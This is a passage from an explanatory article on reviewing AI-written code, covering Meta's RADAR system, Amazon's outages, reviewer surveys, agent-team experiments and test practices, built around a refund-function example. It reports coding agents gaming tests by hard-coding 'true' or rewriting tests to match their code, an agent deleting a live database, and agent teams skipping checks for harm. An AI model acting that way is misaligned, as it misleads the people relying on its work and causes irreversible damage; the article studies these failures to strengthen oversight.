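| Person | An eligible job or a record of recent changes, and a team on call for problems | Safest 5% by default | Yes |

These are typical settings, and each organisation within Meta can choose its own. One set its threshold for automated tools so loosely that the risk score effectively stopped filtering their changes, leaving the filtering to the AI reviewer. But elsewhere the paper gives the 50% and 20% thresholds for the same organisation, so it is unclear how often the score was bypassed.

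A person's change has to meet a stricter threshold than a trusted runbook's. A runbook does one narrow job many times, which gives Meta a record to judge it by, while a person's next change could be almost anything. If two runbooks make identical edits but only one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that one and lets the other continue.

People can still intervene after RADAR approves a change. Changes from automated tools land after a delay, during which a person can reject them. A person who wrote an approved change can land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the human-written change also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives that later review.

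### What Meta keeps for people

RADAR excludes open-source code, code that needs additional reviews, and code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on companies' financial reporting. Meta also permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas.

Meta also excludes runbooks whose names contain certain keywords, such as "test", so that nobody automates changes to the testing system without human oversight. This filter is crude, because a runbook that edits tests under another name could get past it. The AI reviewer counts added tests as a sign of safety. At the shop, a new test that expects "reject" for the refund request on day 33 would therefore look harmless, even though it would enforce the fault. The expected results in ordinary tests need protection as well as the test infrastructure.

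The refund function would be a difficult case for a system like RADAR. Its fault doesn't crash anything, so the shop might never record an incident, and a model trained to predict incidents would be unlikely to give the change a high score. RADAR's AI reviewer is also supposed to check that a change doesn't alter business logic that needs human judgment, so it might send the refund function to a person, but only if it classified the choice between the order date and the delivery date as a business decision. The shop could remove that uncertainty with a rule that any change to refund eligibility goes to the head of customer service.

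### A worked example of the risk score

Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause an incident. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 changes, of which 20 would cause an incident. The figure of 20 is assumed because Meta doesn't publish its own.

| | Changes | Harmful changes | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for people to review | 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 83 |
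| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | 1 in 1,125 |
| Total | 10,000 | 20 | 1 in 500 |

People would read a tenth of the changes, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones. The other eight would get no human review, although an AI reviewer or a test might still stop some of them.

Reviewers can miss a harmful change even when they read it. If they hurried through all 10,000 changes and caught 25% of the 20 harmful ones, they would stop five on average. If they read only the flagged changes, which include 12 of the harmful ones, but read carefully enough to catch 50%, they would stop six. If the extra care raised their success rate only to 40%, they would stop 4.8, slightly fewer than by reading everything. At this setting, sorting helps only if it raises the reviewers' success rate by more than two-thirds, unless the automated checks catch enough harmful changes to make up the difference.

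The example also counts every harmful change equally. A team can undo a bad page layout in minutes, but some damage remains even after the code is reversed. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, who was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on a new laptop, the agent mistook the live system for duplicates and deleted a database holding years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS support, and wrote that letting the agent carry out changes from start to finish had removed the safety checks. An organisation should therefore require a person's approval for changes that delete data or move money, even when the estimated probability of harm is low.

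### Do Meta's results show that RADAR is safe?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, and has handled up to 25,000 in a day. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

These ratios compare changes Meta chose for their low risk with the rest, so they don't show that machines review better than people. In the worked example, harmful changes are 13.5 times as common among the flagged changes as among the others, before anyone has reviewed either group. RADAR adds several more filters, which probably widen the gap. A reviewer who approved every eligible change without reading it might also have a very good record. Adams and colleagues describe the changes RADAR reviews as qualitatively different from those that people typically review.

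The ratios also depend on the researchers' choice to count reverts and incidents as a share of all the changes RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it did not land. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes RADAR landed, the revert rate for those changes would be just over half the rate for other changes, and the incident rate would be about one thirty-first. Both would still be lower. The number of incidents would be more useful than any of these ratios, but the researchers do not report it.

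A footnote comes closer to comparing RADAR with human reviewers. Experts examined every incident, and the footnote's awkward wording seems to mean that they thought a human reviewer would have missed them all. This evidence is relevant, but the experts made their judgments after the fact, and the paper doesn't explain how they reached them.

Meta also relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes. Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they don't report the earlier approval rate or separate incident rates from before and after Meta relaxed the threshold, so readers can't check how much the approval rate rose or whether safety suffered.

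According to the paper, RADAR reduced the median time from submitting a change to closing it by "over 330%" compared with changes that people reviewed. That is impossible, because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. The researchers may mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the reduction about 77%, or that they took 3.3 times as long, which would make it about 70%. They also report a 35% reduction in the time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review. Easy changes would probably have closed faster than average with human reviewers too.

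A fair test would take changes that RADAR is ready to approve and randomly send half of them to people. Each group of 100,000 changes would contain about 89 harmful ones at the rate assumed in the worked example for unflagged changes. RADAR could review that many changes in eight days at its busiest, though finding out how many caused harm would take longer. Until Meta or someone else runs such a test, the results show only that a large company can let machines approve many of its changes without an obvious rise in incidents, not how many faults people would have caught.

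### Amazon's outages and the sign-off rule

Meta considers the author as one of several signs of risk. Amazon reportedly made authorship the main criterion, after its shopping site had four severe incidents in a single week. NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, gives details of two:

| Date | What happened | Orders lost | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2, 2026 | Checkout showed wrong delivery times | 120,000 | Partly Amazon's AI tool Q |
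| March 5, 2026 | Customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours | 6.3 million | A change released without the formal documentation and approval process |

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for Amazon's website infrastructure, devoted a weekly meeting to the outages. In a briefing note, he told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Amazon had long required ordinary code reviews, but The Decoder points out that a separate approval for AI output was new.

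An early version of a document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, the company says, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

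The disagreement is partly about which failures to attribute to AI. If an engineer follows wrong advice from an AI tool and writes the code by hand, the tool contributed to the failure even though it didn't write the code. The deleted reference shows that someone at Amazon thought AI-assisted changes had played a part, but that person may have been wrong, and the deletion may have been a correction.

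### Would the rule have prevented the outages?

On either account, the sign-off rule matches the outages poorly. According to Business Insider's documents, the March 5 outage was caused by a change that skipped an existing approval process. That outage led to about 50 times as many lost orders as the one on March 2. If people can get around one approval, adding another won't help much unless the software blocks changes that don't have it. And if Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, probably the one on March 2, the rule would not have applied to the larger outage.

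The rule might have helped with the wiki, because a senior engineer may have known that the page was out of date. But a colleague of any rank who maintained that system might have known too. Someone would also have had to describe the change as AI-assisted, and an engineer who only asked a tool for advice might not have done that.

According to public reports, Amazon soon took a different approach. NDTV describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 Tier-1 systems, which can directly affect customers. Engineers changing these systems had to get two people to review their work, use a documentation and approval tool, and pass automated checks against Amazon's reliability rules. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* lists ordering and payments among the systems covered.

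The reset sorts changes by the system they affect instead of by the author. It would apply equally to a senior engineer's handwritten change and a beginner's AI-assisted one, so Amazon could introduce it and still truthfully deny having a special rule for engineers who use AI. Sorting by system also fits the reported causes better, which Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* lists as changes that could affect many systems at once, weak safeguards, corrupted data and bypassed authorisation.

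It isn't clear whether Amazon ever enforced the sign-off rule, and no published report seems to cover what happened when the 90 days ended. In October 2026, Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers to stress the outcome of their work over the tools they use, according to *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026).

Sorting changes by author still has some justification, because beginners have more trouble checking AI-written code. But AI assistance is now too common to narrow down which changes need extra review. At the company with the doubling target, a rule like Amazon's would have sent senior engineers nearly everything their junior colleagues produced, including spelling corrections. The senior engineers' own AI-written payment code would still have gone through the normal process.

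### How reviewers say they sort AI-written changes

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. The researchers asked them to imagine changes that had passed the automated checks and say how likely they were to accept each without further explanation. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

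| Type of change | Human-written | AI-written | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 12.6 |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 18.4 |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 18.0 |
| Restructuring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% | 32.6 |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 10.9 |
| Code where several things happen at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 |
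| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.9 |

The type of change mattered much more than whether a human or an AI wrote it. For human-written code, reviewers' willingness was 78 points lower for security changes than for cleanup, while the largest gap between human-written and AI-written changes was 33 points. These reviewers would want an explanation for a security change no matter who wrote it.

The figures probably overstate the effect of authorship. Everyone answered the questions about human-written changes first, and the questions about AI-written ones put more emphasis on human explanation, as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge. Respondents also said what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do when 30 changes are waiting for review.

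The respondents and Meta's AI reviewer differ most on restructuring. RADAR treats restructuring that doesn't alter behaviour as a sign of safety, but only a fifth of the respondents would accept an AI-written change of this kind without further explanation. Their caution is reasonable, because passing tests are evidence of unchanged behaviour only for the behaviour they check. Meta's AI reviewer does check whether behaviour has changed, but mostly by reading the code. The respondents were less cautious about added tests, perhaps not cautious enough given how often model-written tests enforce faulty behaviour.

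Reviewers also sort changes by how well the author has prepared them. Before starting on an AI-written change, 66.5% want the automated checks to pass, 56.9% want a clear description and 41.8% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19.2% apply the same criteria whoever the author is. The most common reason to put off a review was a vague or generic AI-generated description, which 64.9% selected. About half put off very large changes that the author hasn't divided into parts, and about half put off changes that alter behaviour but have no tests.

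These conditions are mainly about who does the work. One respondent thought it unfair when AI "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". It's sensible to require preparation before a review starts, but preparation is a bad reason to skip the review, because it's a poor substitute for judging the risk. A coding agent can produce a clear description, tidy parts and passing tests for the refund function without anyone noticing the wrong date.

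When asked which team guideline they would change, 15% of those who gave usable answers wanted to send risky changes to specific people. They suggested that the responsible expert approve permission changes, and that product or legal staff approve AI-generated wording in sensitive areas. A third wanted evidence that fits the change, such as a plan for undoing a database migration, instead of a general request for tests. The shop could adopt both ideas by requiring anyone who changes the refund function to include the result for a late parcel and get approval from the head of customer service.

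### When agents leave the checking to each other

An organisation may still face these choices if it has several agents review each other's work. Bhati cites a benchmark, CooperBench, in which agents were about 30% less successful when they cooperated on coding tasks than when one agent did both parts alone. Agents working together may also check less for harm.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient.

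No program could both catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. To catch 95% of the cases, a program had to treat at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost per patient to at least $1,445. The budget allowed it to treat at most 14, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The agents knew about both goals and had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

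Teams of agents generally wrote programs that caught fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's behaviour alone, or in a team on another task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave.

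Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored an estimated 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and attempted a fix. On the news task, this explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

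Peer review did not reliably close the gap, whether each programmer had a reviewer, programmers reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everything, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. Making every agent personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the system's safety requirements with one agent that was responsible for meeting them and could edit any file. This only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

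The experiments used only Claude models and measured how agents balance conflicting goals, not how well they find bugs. The results are still a reason not to rely on the number of approvals. At the shop, one agent could write the refund function, another could test it and a third could review it, all competently, without anyone trying a late parcel in the finished shop. The same can happen among people, for instance if a colleague assumes that RADAR has already checked a change that is still waiting for its later review.

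In the experiment, an agent was responsible for making sure the whole system was tested, so a team doesn't necessarily need a person for that. It does need a person when the goals conflict. The agents could not have learned from testing how many missed sepsis cases were acceptable to stay within the budget. A hospital should decide that before any agent starts writing code, and a person should review any change that would alter the decision, however low the change's risk score.

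## What should engineers check when they cannot read every line?

Engineers who can't read every line can still check what the software should do, and then ask for good evidence that it does. Two teams that work roughly this way have described their methods in detail, and several companies recommend something similar. Experiments support some of the steps, but nobody seems to have measured whether a team that shifts its attention from the code to what the software should do ends up with fewer faults.

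### Approving the specification first

A misunderstanding is probably easiest to fix before the agent has written anything. Eisele (2026) argues in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that work with coding agents needs a specification detailed enough to check whether the code is correct. A course from Anthropic recommends that AI reviewers make the same passes over every pull request, while people consider whether the change does what the plan intended and whether the risk is acceptable.

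This is advice, though some measurements support it. Agents did far better with complete requirements in Li and colleagues' study, and with a human checklist in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, so a good specification and a good list of tests clearly help a lot. But neither experiment had people review a bad specification or test list, so the results don't show how often a reviewer would notice what was missing.

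A refund specification that gives only "30 days" leaves out whether the period starts at order or delivery, but a reviewer could easily approve it because it looks complete. Asking for an example makes the gap harder to miss. To write "ordered on day 0, delivered on day 6, requested on day 33: accept", someone has to decide which date counts, and the head of customer service can check that line without knowing how to program. The person who approves the test plan should also read what it leaves out, because nobody will look at the omissions later.

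### Keeping expected results away from the coding agent

People can control the expected results without writing every test by writing the rule and a few acceptance scenarios, then letting a model write the rest. Each scenario describes what a user does from start to finish and what should happen. The main measured evidence for this approach comes from Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that models' tests detected more faults when written from a description in a fresh session than when written in the conversation that had just produced the code.

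Another proposal is to hide some scenarios from the agent that writes the code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) reports that agents used by a team at StrongDM, a security software company, took shortcuts to pass narrow tests, such as writing a function that always returned "true". Agents could also rewrite tests in the codebase to match the code. The team therefore stores many of its scenarios outside the codebase, much as machine-learning developers hold back some examples from training to check whether a model works on data it hasn't seen.

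The cheating rates in Gray Swan's tracker show that the problem is real. McCarthy doesn't compare results with and without hidden scenarios, so it is unknown how much they reduce cheating. They may also become less effective over time. If the agent gets a detailed report each time a hidden scenario fails, it will eventually learn what the scenario contains, and the team will need new ones.

### Changes to existing tests

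An agent that edits an old test can remove the only warning that its new code is wrong, so some teams may want to require separate approval for such edits. At present, human review of agents' test changes seems to be less common than review of some of their other changes. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, analysed merged pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects. Among projects that merged some changes without human review, 69% of agents' test changes had no human review, compared with 41% of their restructuring and 25% of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14% across types of change.

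The researchers suggest that projects decide what to review based on how risky it seems. If so, many projects consider tests the safest thing for an agent to change. That is reasonable for a new test that can be thrown away, but much less reasonable for an edit that changes "accept" to "reject" in a test the shop has relied on for a year. The GitHub figures don't distinguish new tests from edits to existing ones.

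Changing a test's expected result is sometimes right, because correcting the refund function means also correcting any test that expects the wrong date. The reviewer should see the old and new expected results side by side, along with the requirement that justifies the change. An agent that can't point to a requirement should leave the test alone and report the conflict. This check would take little time per edit, though no study seems to have measured how many faults it would stop.

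### Evidence of behaviour and staged release

The most detailed account of checking behaviour comes from the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the product's own code and that most of the reading is now automated too. The team considers "did a human read the code?" an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

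Before a pull request exists, Claude has to run a check, such as the tests, a build, or a screenshot comparison with the design, and show the output. A second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's conversation. Automated checks then run, along with separate AI reviews for bugs and security, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

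Merged changes go behind a flag, a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release. Anthropic's staff use the feature first, then customers who have chosen the latest version, and finally those on the stable version. The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems.

From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled while the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is the best measured result for any of these methods, but it has several weaknesses. If the number of changes exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, the team would still have made 20% more reverts in total. The team also fixes some faults with another change instead of a revert, so the reverted share can fall without the code getting better. There was no comparison group, Claude improved during those months, and Anthropic sells the product that does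 the reviewing.

Evidence of behaviour shows only how the code handles a particular case, so the reviewer should choose that case in advance. For this function, it should be a late parcel. Otherwise, a coding agent could attach an honest screenshot of the shop accepting a refund request on day 20, which would not show how the function handles late parcels.

Staged release has a similar limit. Suppose the shop gets 2,000 refund requests a month and 1% of them fall in the days on which the rule and the code disagree. The faulty function would wrongly reject 20 customers a month. If the shop first released it to 5% of customers, it would wrongly reject about one a month. That protects the other 19 but makes the fault very hard to notice, because a wrongful rejection looks like an ordinary one, while a crash would show up in monitoring within minutes.

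The makers of AWS's coding tool Kiro advise letting an agent monitor each deployment, check how the software behaves in production and start on a fix if something gets worse. To catch the refund fault, the agent would have to count rejections made within 30 days of delivery. Someone would have to give it the right rule first, so monitoring still needs a correct oracle.

### Teams that have stopped reading code

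StrongDM's AI team goes much further than Anthropic's. Its rules forbid people to write or review code. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the three-person team in October 2025, when it was three months old and already had working demonstrations. Willison found the choice of product striking because the software managed users' permissions across several connected services, and few people would expect a company to leave security code unread.

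The team relies on running a large number of tests. It used coding agents to build working imitations of six services its software depends on, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs, mostly from their public documentation. Simulated users can then run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching the real services' usage limits. A language model judges the results, and the team tracks what it calls satisfaction, the fraction of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user.

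An average like this can hide a broken rule. If the shop ran 100 scenarios ten times each, a refund function that always failed the one late-parcel scenario and passed the rest would still score 99%. The shop would need to require a perfect score on rules that must never be broken. The imitations can also hide a fault. If the imitation courier reported every parcel as delivered on the day of the order, no number of runs would reveal the faulty refunds.

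People on such a team still read specifications. One of StrongDM's public releases, a coding agent called Attractor, came as three documents specifying the software in detail, with no code. Willison compares the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside quality-assurance team, which is expensive but effective. That comparison seems fair, but McCarthy's account gives no defect figures, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works.

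The method is expensive. McCarthy says that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for model use, has room for improvement. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average cost of $15 to $25 per in-depth AI review, so $1,000 would pay for at least 40.

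### What else does reading code do?

The main argument for reading code is that it helps the team understand the code, which holds whether or not people are better at finding bugs. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, points out that review trains junior engineers, spreads knowledge through the team and builds collective ownership. Meta's RADAR team names the loss of this knowledge as something to watch, and the Claude Code team counts shared understanding as one of review's two purposes.

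Agarwal and colleagues found a more pointed version of the argument among practitioners. Some fear that even an attentive reviewer who concentrates on intent and architecture builds up "comprehension debt", a growing body of code that nobody on the team understands. One wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." An engineer at the shop could approve every refund scenario for two years and still not know where to look when refunds stopped.

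This fear is plausible, but agents can explain unfamiliar code on request, and engineers have always had to repair code they never reviewed. An experiment could settle much of the question. For six months, some engineers would review only specifications and scenarios while others read the code. Both groups would then diagnose the same production faults with an agent's help.

Accountability is a separate worry. According to Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026), StrongDM's approach inverts the way we assign responsibility for software, and existing regulation is not ready for it. Houck describes research in which developers wanted AI to flag risky changes, but not to merge code by itself or take final accountability. Engineers can stay accountable without reading every line, however. Kiro's makers say that engineers are responsible for whatever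 ships under their name, but recommend line-by-line reading mainly at first, until engineers know where the model tends to fail.

Some of the disagreement arises because people have different jobs. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says that the right amount of review depends on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on a prototype with no users can rely on tests, because nobody else needs to understand the code and a failure would do little damage. Osmani also co-wrote the Claude Code team's account, so the two sources are not independent.

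Morale matters too. In Photoroom's *Senior Claude Reviewer Is Not a Good Use of Engineering Talent*, an engineer predicts that talented people will leave the profession if the job becomes reviewing agents' changes all day. In research that Houck cites, developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review. So developers want people to keep the final say, but would rather not do much of the reading that an informed decision requires.

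### How common is each view?

For *3100 Opinions*, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, had language models label the ideas in a random sample of 3,100, and used those ideas to build a theory of how AI affects review. The paper doesn't count how many practitioners hold each view, and a count from this sample would mean little because the researchers deliberately balanced it. They paired web searches for one view with searches for the opposite view, and told one labelling model to read critically and another to read appreciatively.

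The study is more useful for showing where its sources agree and disagree. Its theory has 67 causal relationships, such as heavier workloads leading to shallower reviews, and the sources seriously disagreed about the direction of only three: whether automated review improves code quality, whether it improves security, and whether review policies slow changes down. The researchers think the effect on speed depends on the policy, since one that sends only risky changes to people can speed up the rest.

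Projects' actual practice is a better guide to how common unread code is. In the GitHub data, the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the rate of about 14% for human-written changes. Merging without review was never the norm, since the median project reviewed almost all of its agent-written changes in every month. The share of projects that merged all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Duma and colleagues found much less human review, but their sample included changes that were never merged, and Agarwal and colleagues count a comment from the developer who ran the agent as a review.

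Whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool determines whether the developer using it is an independent reviewer or is reviewing their own work. This matters because, in an average project, that developer was the only person involved in 40.1% of agent-written changes, whereas 21.5% of human-written changes had no human participant except their author.

### Amazon's guideline for engineers

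Amazon's revised role guideline of October 2026 is about how the company judges engineers, so it doesn't directly support either side. In the memo that Terkowitz introduced, senior engineers say they considered how much the guideline should focus on AI and decided to focus on what stays the same, which is how an engineer's work affects customers, the business and the team. They call token use, tool adoption, and counts of code changes and reviews deeply flawed measures, although these have correlated well with results so far. Making them targets could add cost and complexity.

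Managers should look into unusually low or high AI use, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026). Engineers whose work doesn't benefit from current tools should document this, and the memo calls the lack of benefit "a finding, not a failing".

The warning about targets also applies to review. A company that rewarded engineers for the number of reviews they completed would get more approvals without comments. Judging engineers by outcomes avoids this, but according to the memo, outcomes can arrive late and be hard to separate from other trends. By the time customers complain about rejected refunds, the engineer who approved the function may have changed teams.

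### Independence in safety standards

Industries where software failures can kill people have long had rules on who may check whose work. Under DO-178C, the standard that aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer does it or a tool provides an equivalent check. More of the standard's objectives require independence as the consequences of failure get worse. When independence is required for tests based on detailed requirements, the person who writes the tests should not be the one who wrote the code.

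The US Food and Drug Administration is less strict in its 2002 guidance on software validation for medical devices. It warns that validating your own work is extremely difficult and prefers an independent evaluation when possible, especially for riskier products. A company can use its own staff for this if they took no part in the design.

Both documents are older than coding agents, and neither covers whether two sessions of the same model are independent. The purpose of the rules suggests caution about assuming they are. A fresh session hasn't seen the first one's code, but it may misread an ambiguous requirement in the same way. Two people can have this problem too. If the author and the checker both get the refund rule from the shop's help page, the checker's approval adds very little.

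### The refund rule as a procedure

The shop could combine several of these proposals in a procedure for its refund function.

1. A senior engineer writes the rule, which is that the shop accepts refund requests up to and including the 30th day after delivery. The engineer adds two boundary cases for an order placed on day 0 and delivered on day 6. The shop should accept a request on day 36 and reject one on day 37. The engineer also lists the exclusions, which are the payment itself, because other tests cover it, and orders that arrive in several parcels, because the shop has no rule for them yet.
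2. A model that has not seen any code expands the cases. It tries every delivery date from day 0 to day 10, with one request 30 days after delivery and another 31 days after. This makes 22 cases, including the original two.
3. A second person, preferably from customer service, checks the rule, the boundary cases and a few of the model's expected results against the terms of sale.
4. A coding agent writes the function. It sees the rule and the two boundary cases, but not the other 20.
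5. The team runs all 22 cases and has the agent fix any failures. It then plants faults in the function to see whether the tests notice.

If the agent counts from the order date, the day 36 case fails on the first run, because the function rejects a request that the shop should accept. So do nine of the other cases. The engineer's choice of a late parcel in step 1 is what exposes the fault, but later steps can make up for a weaker start:

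| What goes wrong earlier | Where the order-date error comes to light |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The day 36 boundary case fails |
| Both boundary cases use same-day delivery | Ten of the model's cases fail |
| The model copies the same-day delivery too | A planted fault survives |
| The engineer writes "purchase" instead of "delivery" | The second person notices, if they read the terms of sale |
| The engineer and the second person both use the help page | A customer complains |

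The planted fault in the third row swaps the order date and the delivery date. These dates are the same in tests with same-day delivery, so those tests pass with or without the swap, which shows the team that it needs a test where the parcel arrives after the order date. Changing the 30 to 31 would not reveal this gap, because a same-day delivery test with a request on day 31 would catch that change. Common mutation tools mostly make small changes of that kind, so someone may have to ask for the swap specifically.

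### What it costs and where it can fail

Suppose the senior engineer spends 30 minutes on this, the second person spends 20, and they spend another ten between them on planted faults that survive. They have then spent an hour on a function they could read in two minutes. At the company with the doubling target, the average developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, so an hour for each would take more than a quarter of a 160-hour month. The shop should reserve the full procedure for rules that move money or could otherwise do serious harm.

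The effort is easier to justify if the code changes often. The 22 cases are based on the rule, so they still work after an agent rewrites the function, and the shop can rerun them with almost no work. When the refund policy changes, someone has to update the rule and have the new expected results checked. Until then, the tests will still check the code against the old policy.

All 22 cases could also pass while customers get the wrong answer. The function may be correct, but the web page that calls it could send the order date in the delivery date field. At least one case should therefore start with a customer clicking the refund button for a late parcel.

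Engineers should also check the cases that the tests exclude. For example, no test checks what the function does when an order arrives in two parcels. Until the shop decides which delivery starts the 30 days, the function should send those requests to a person.
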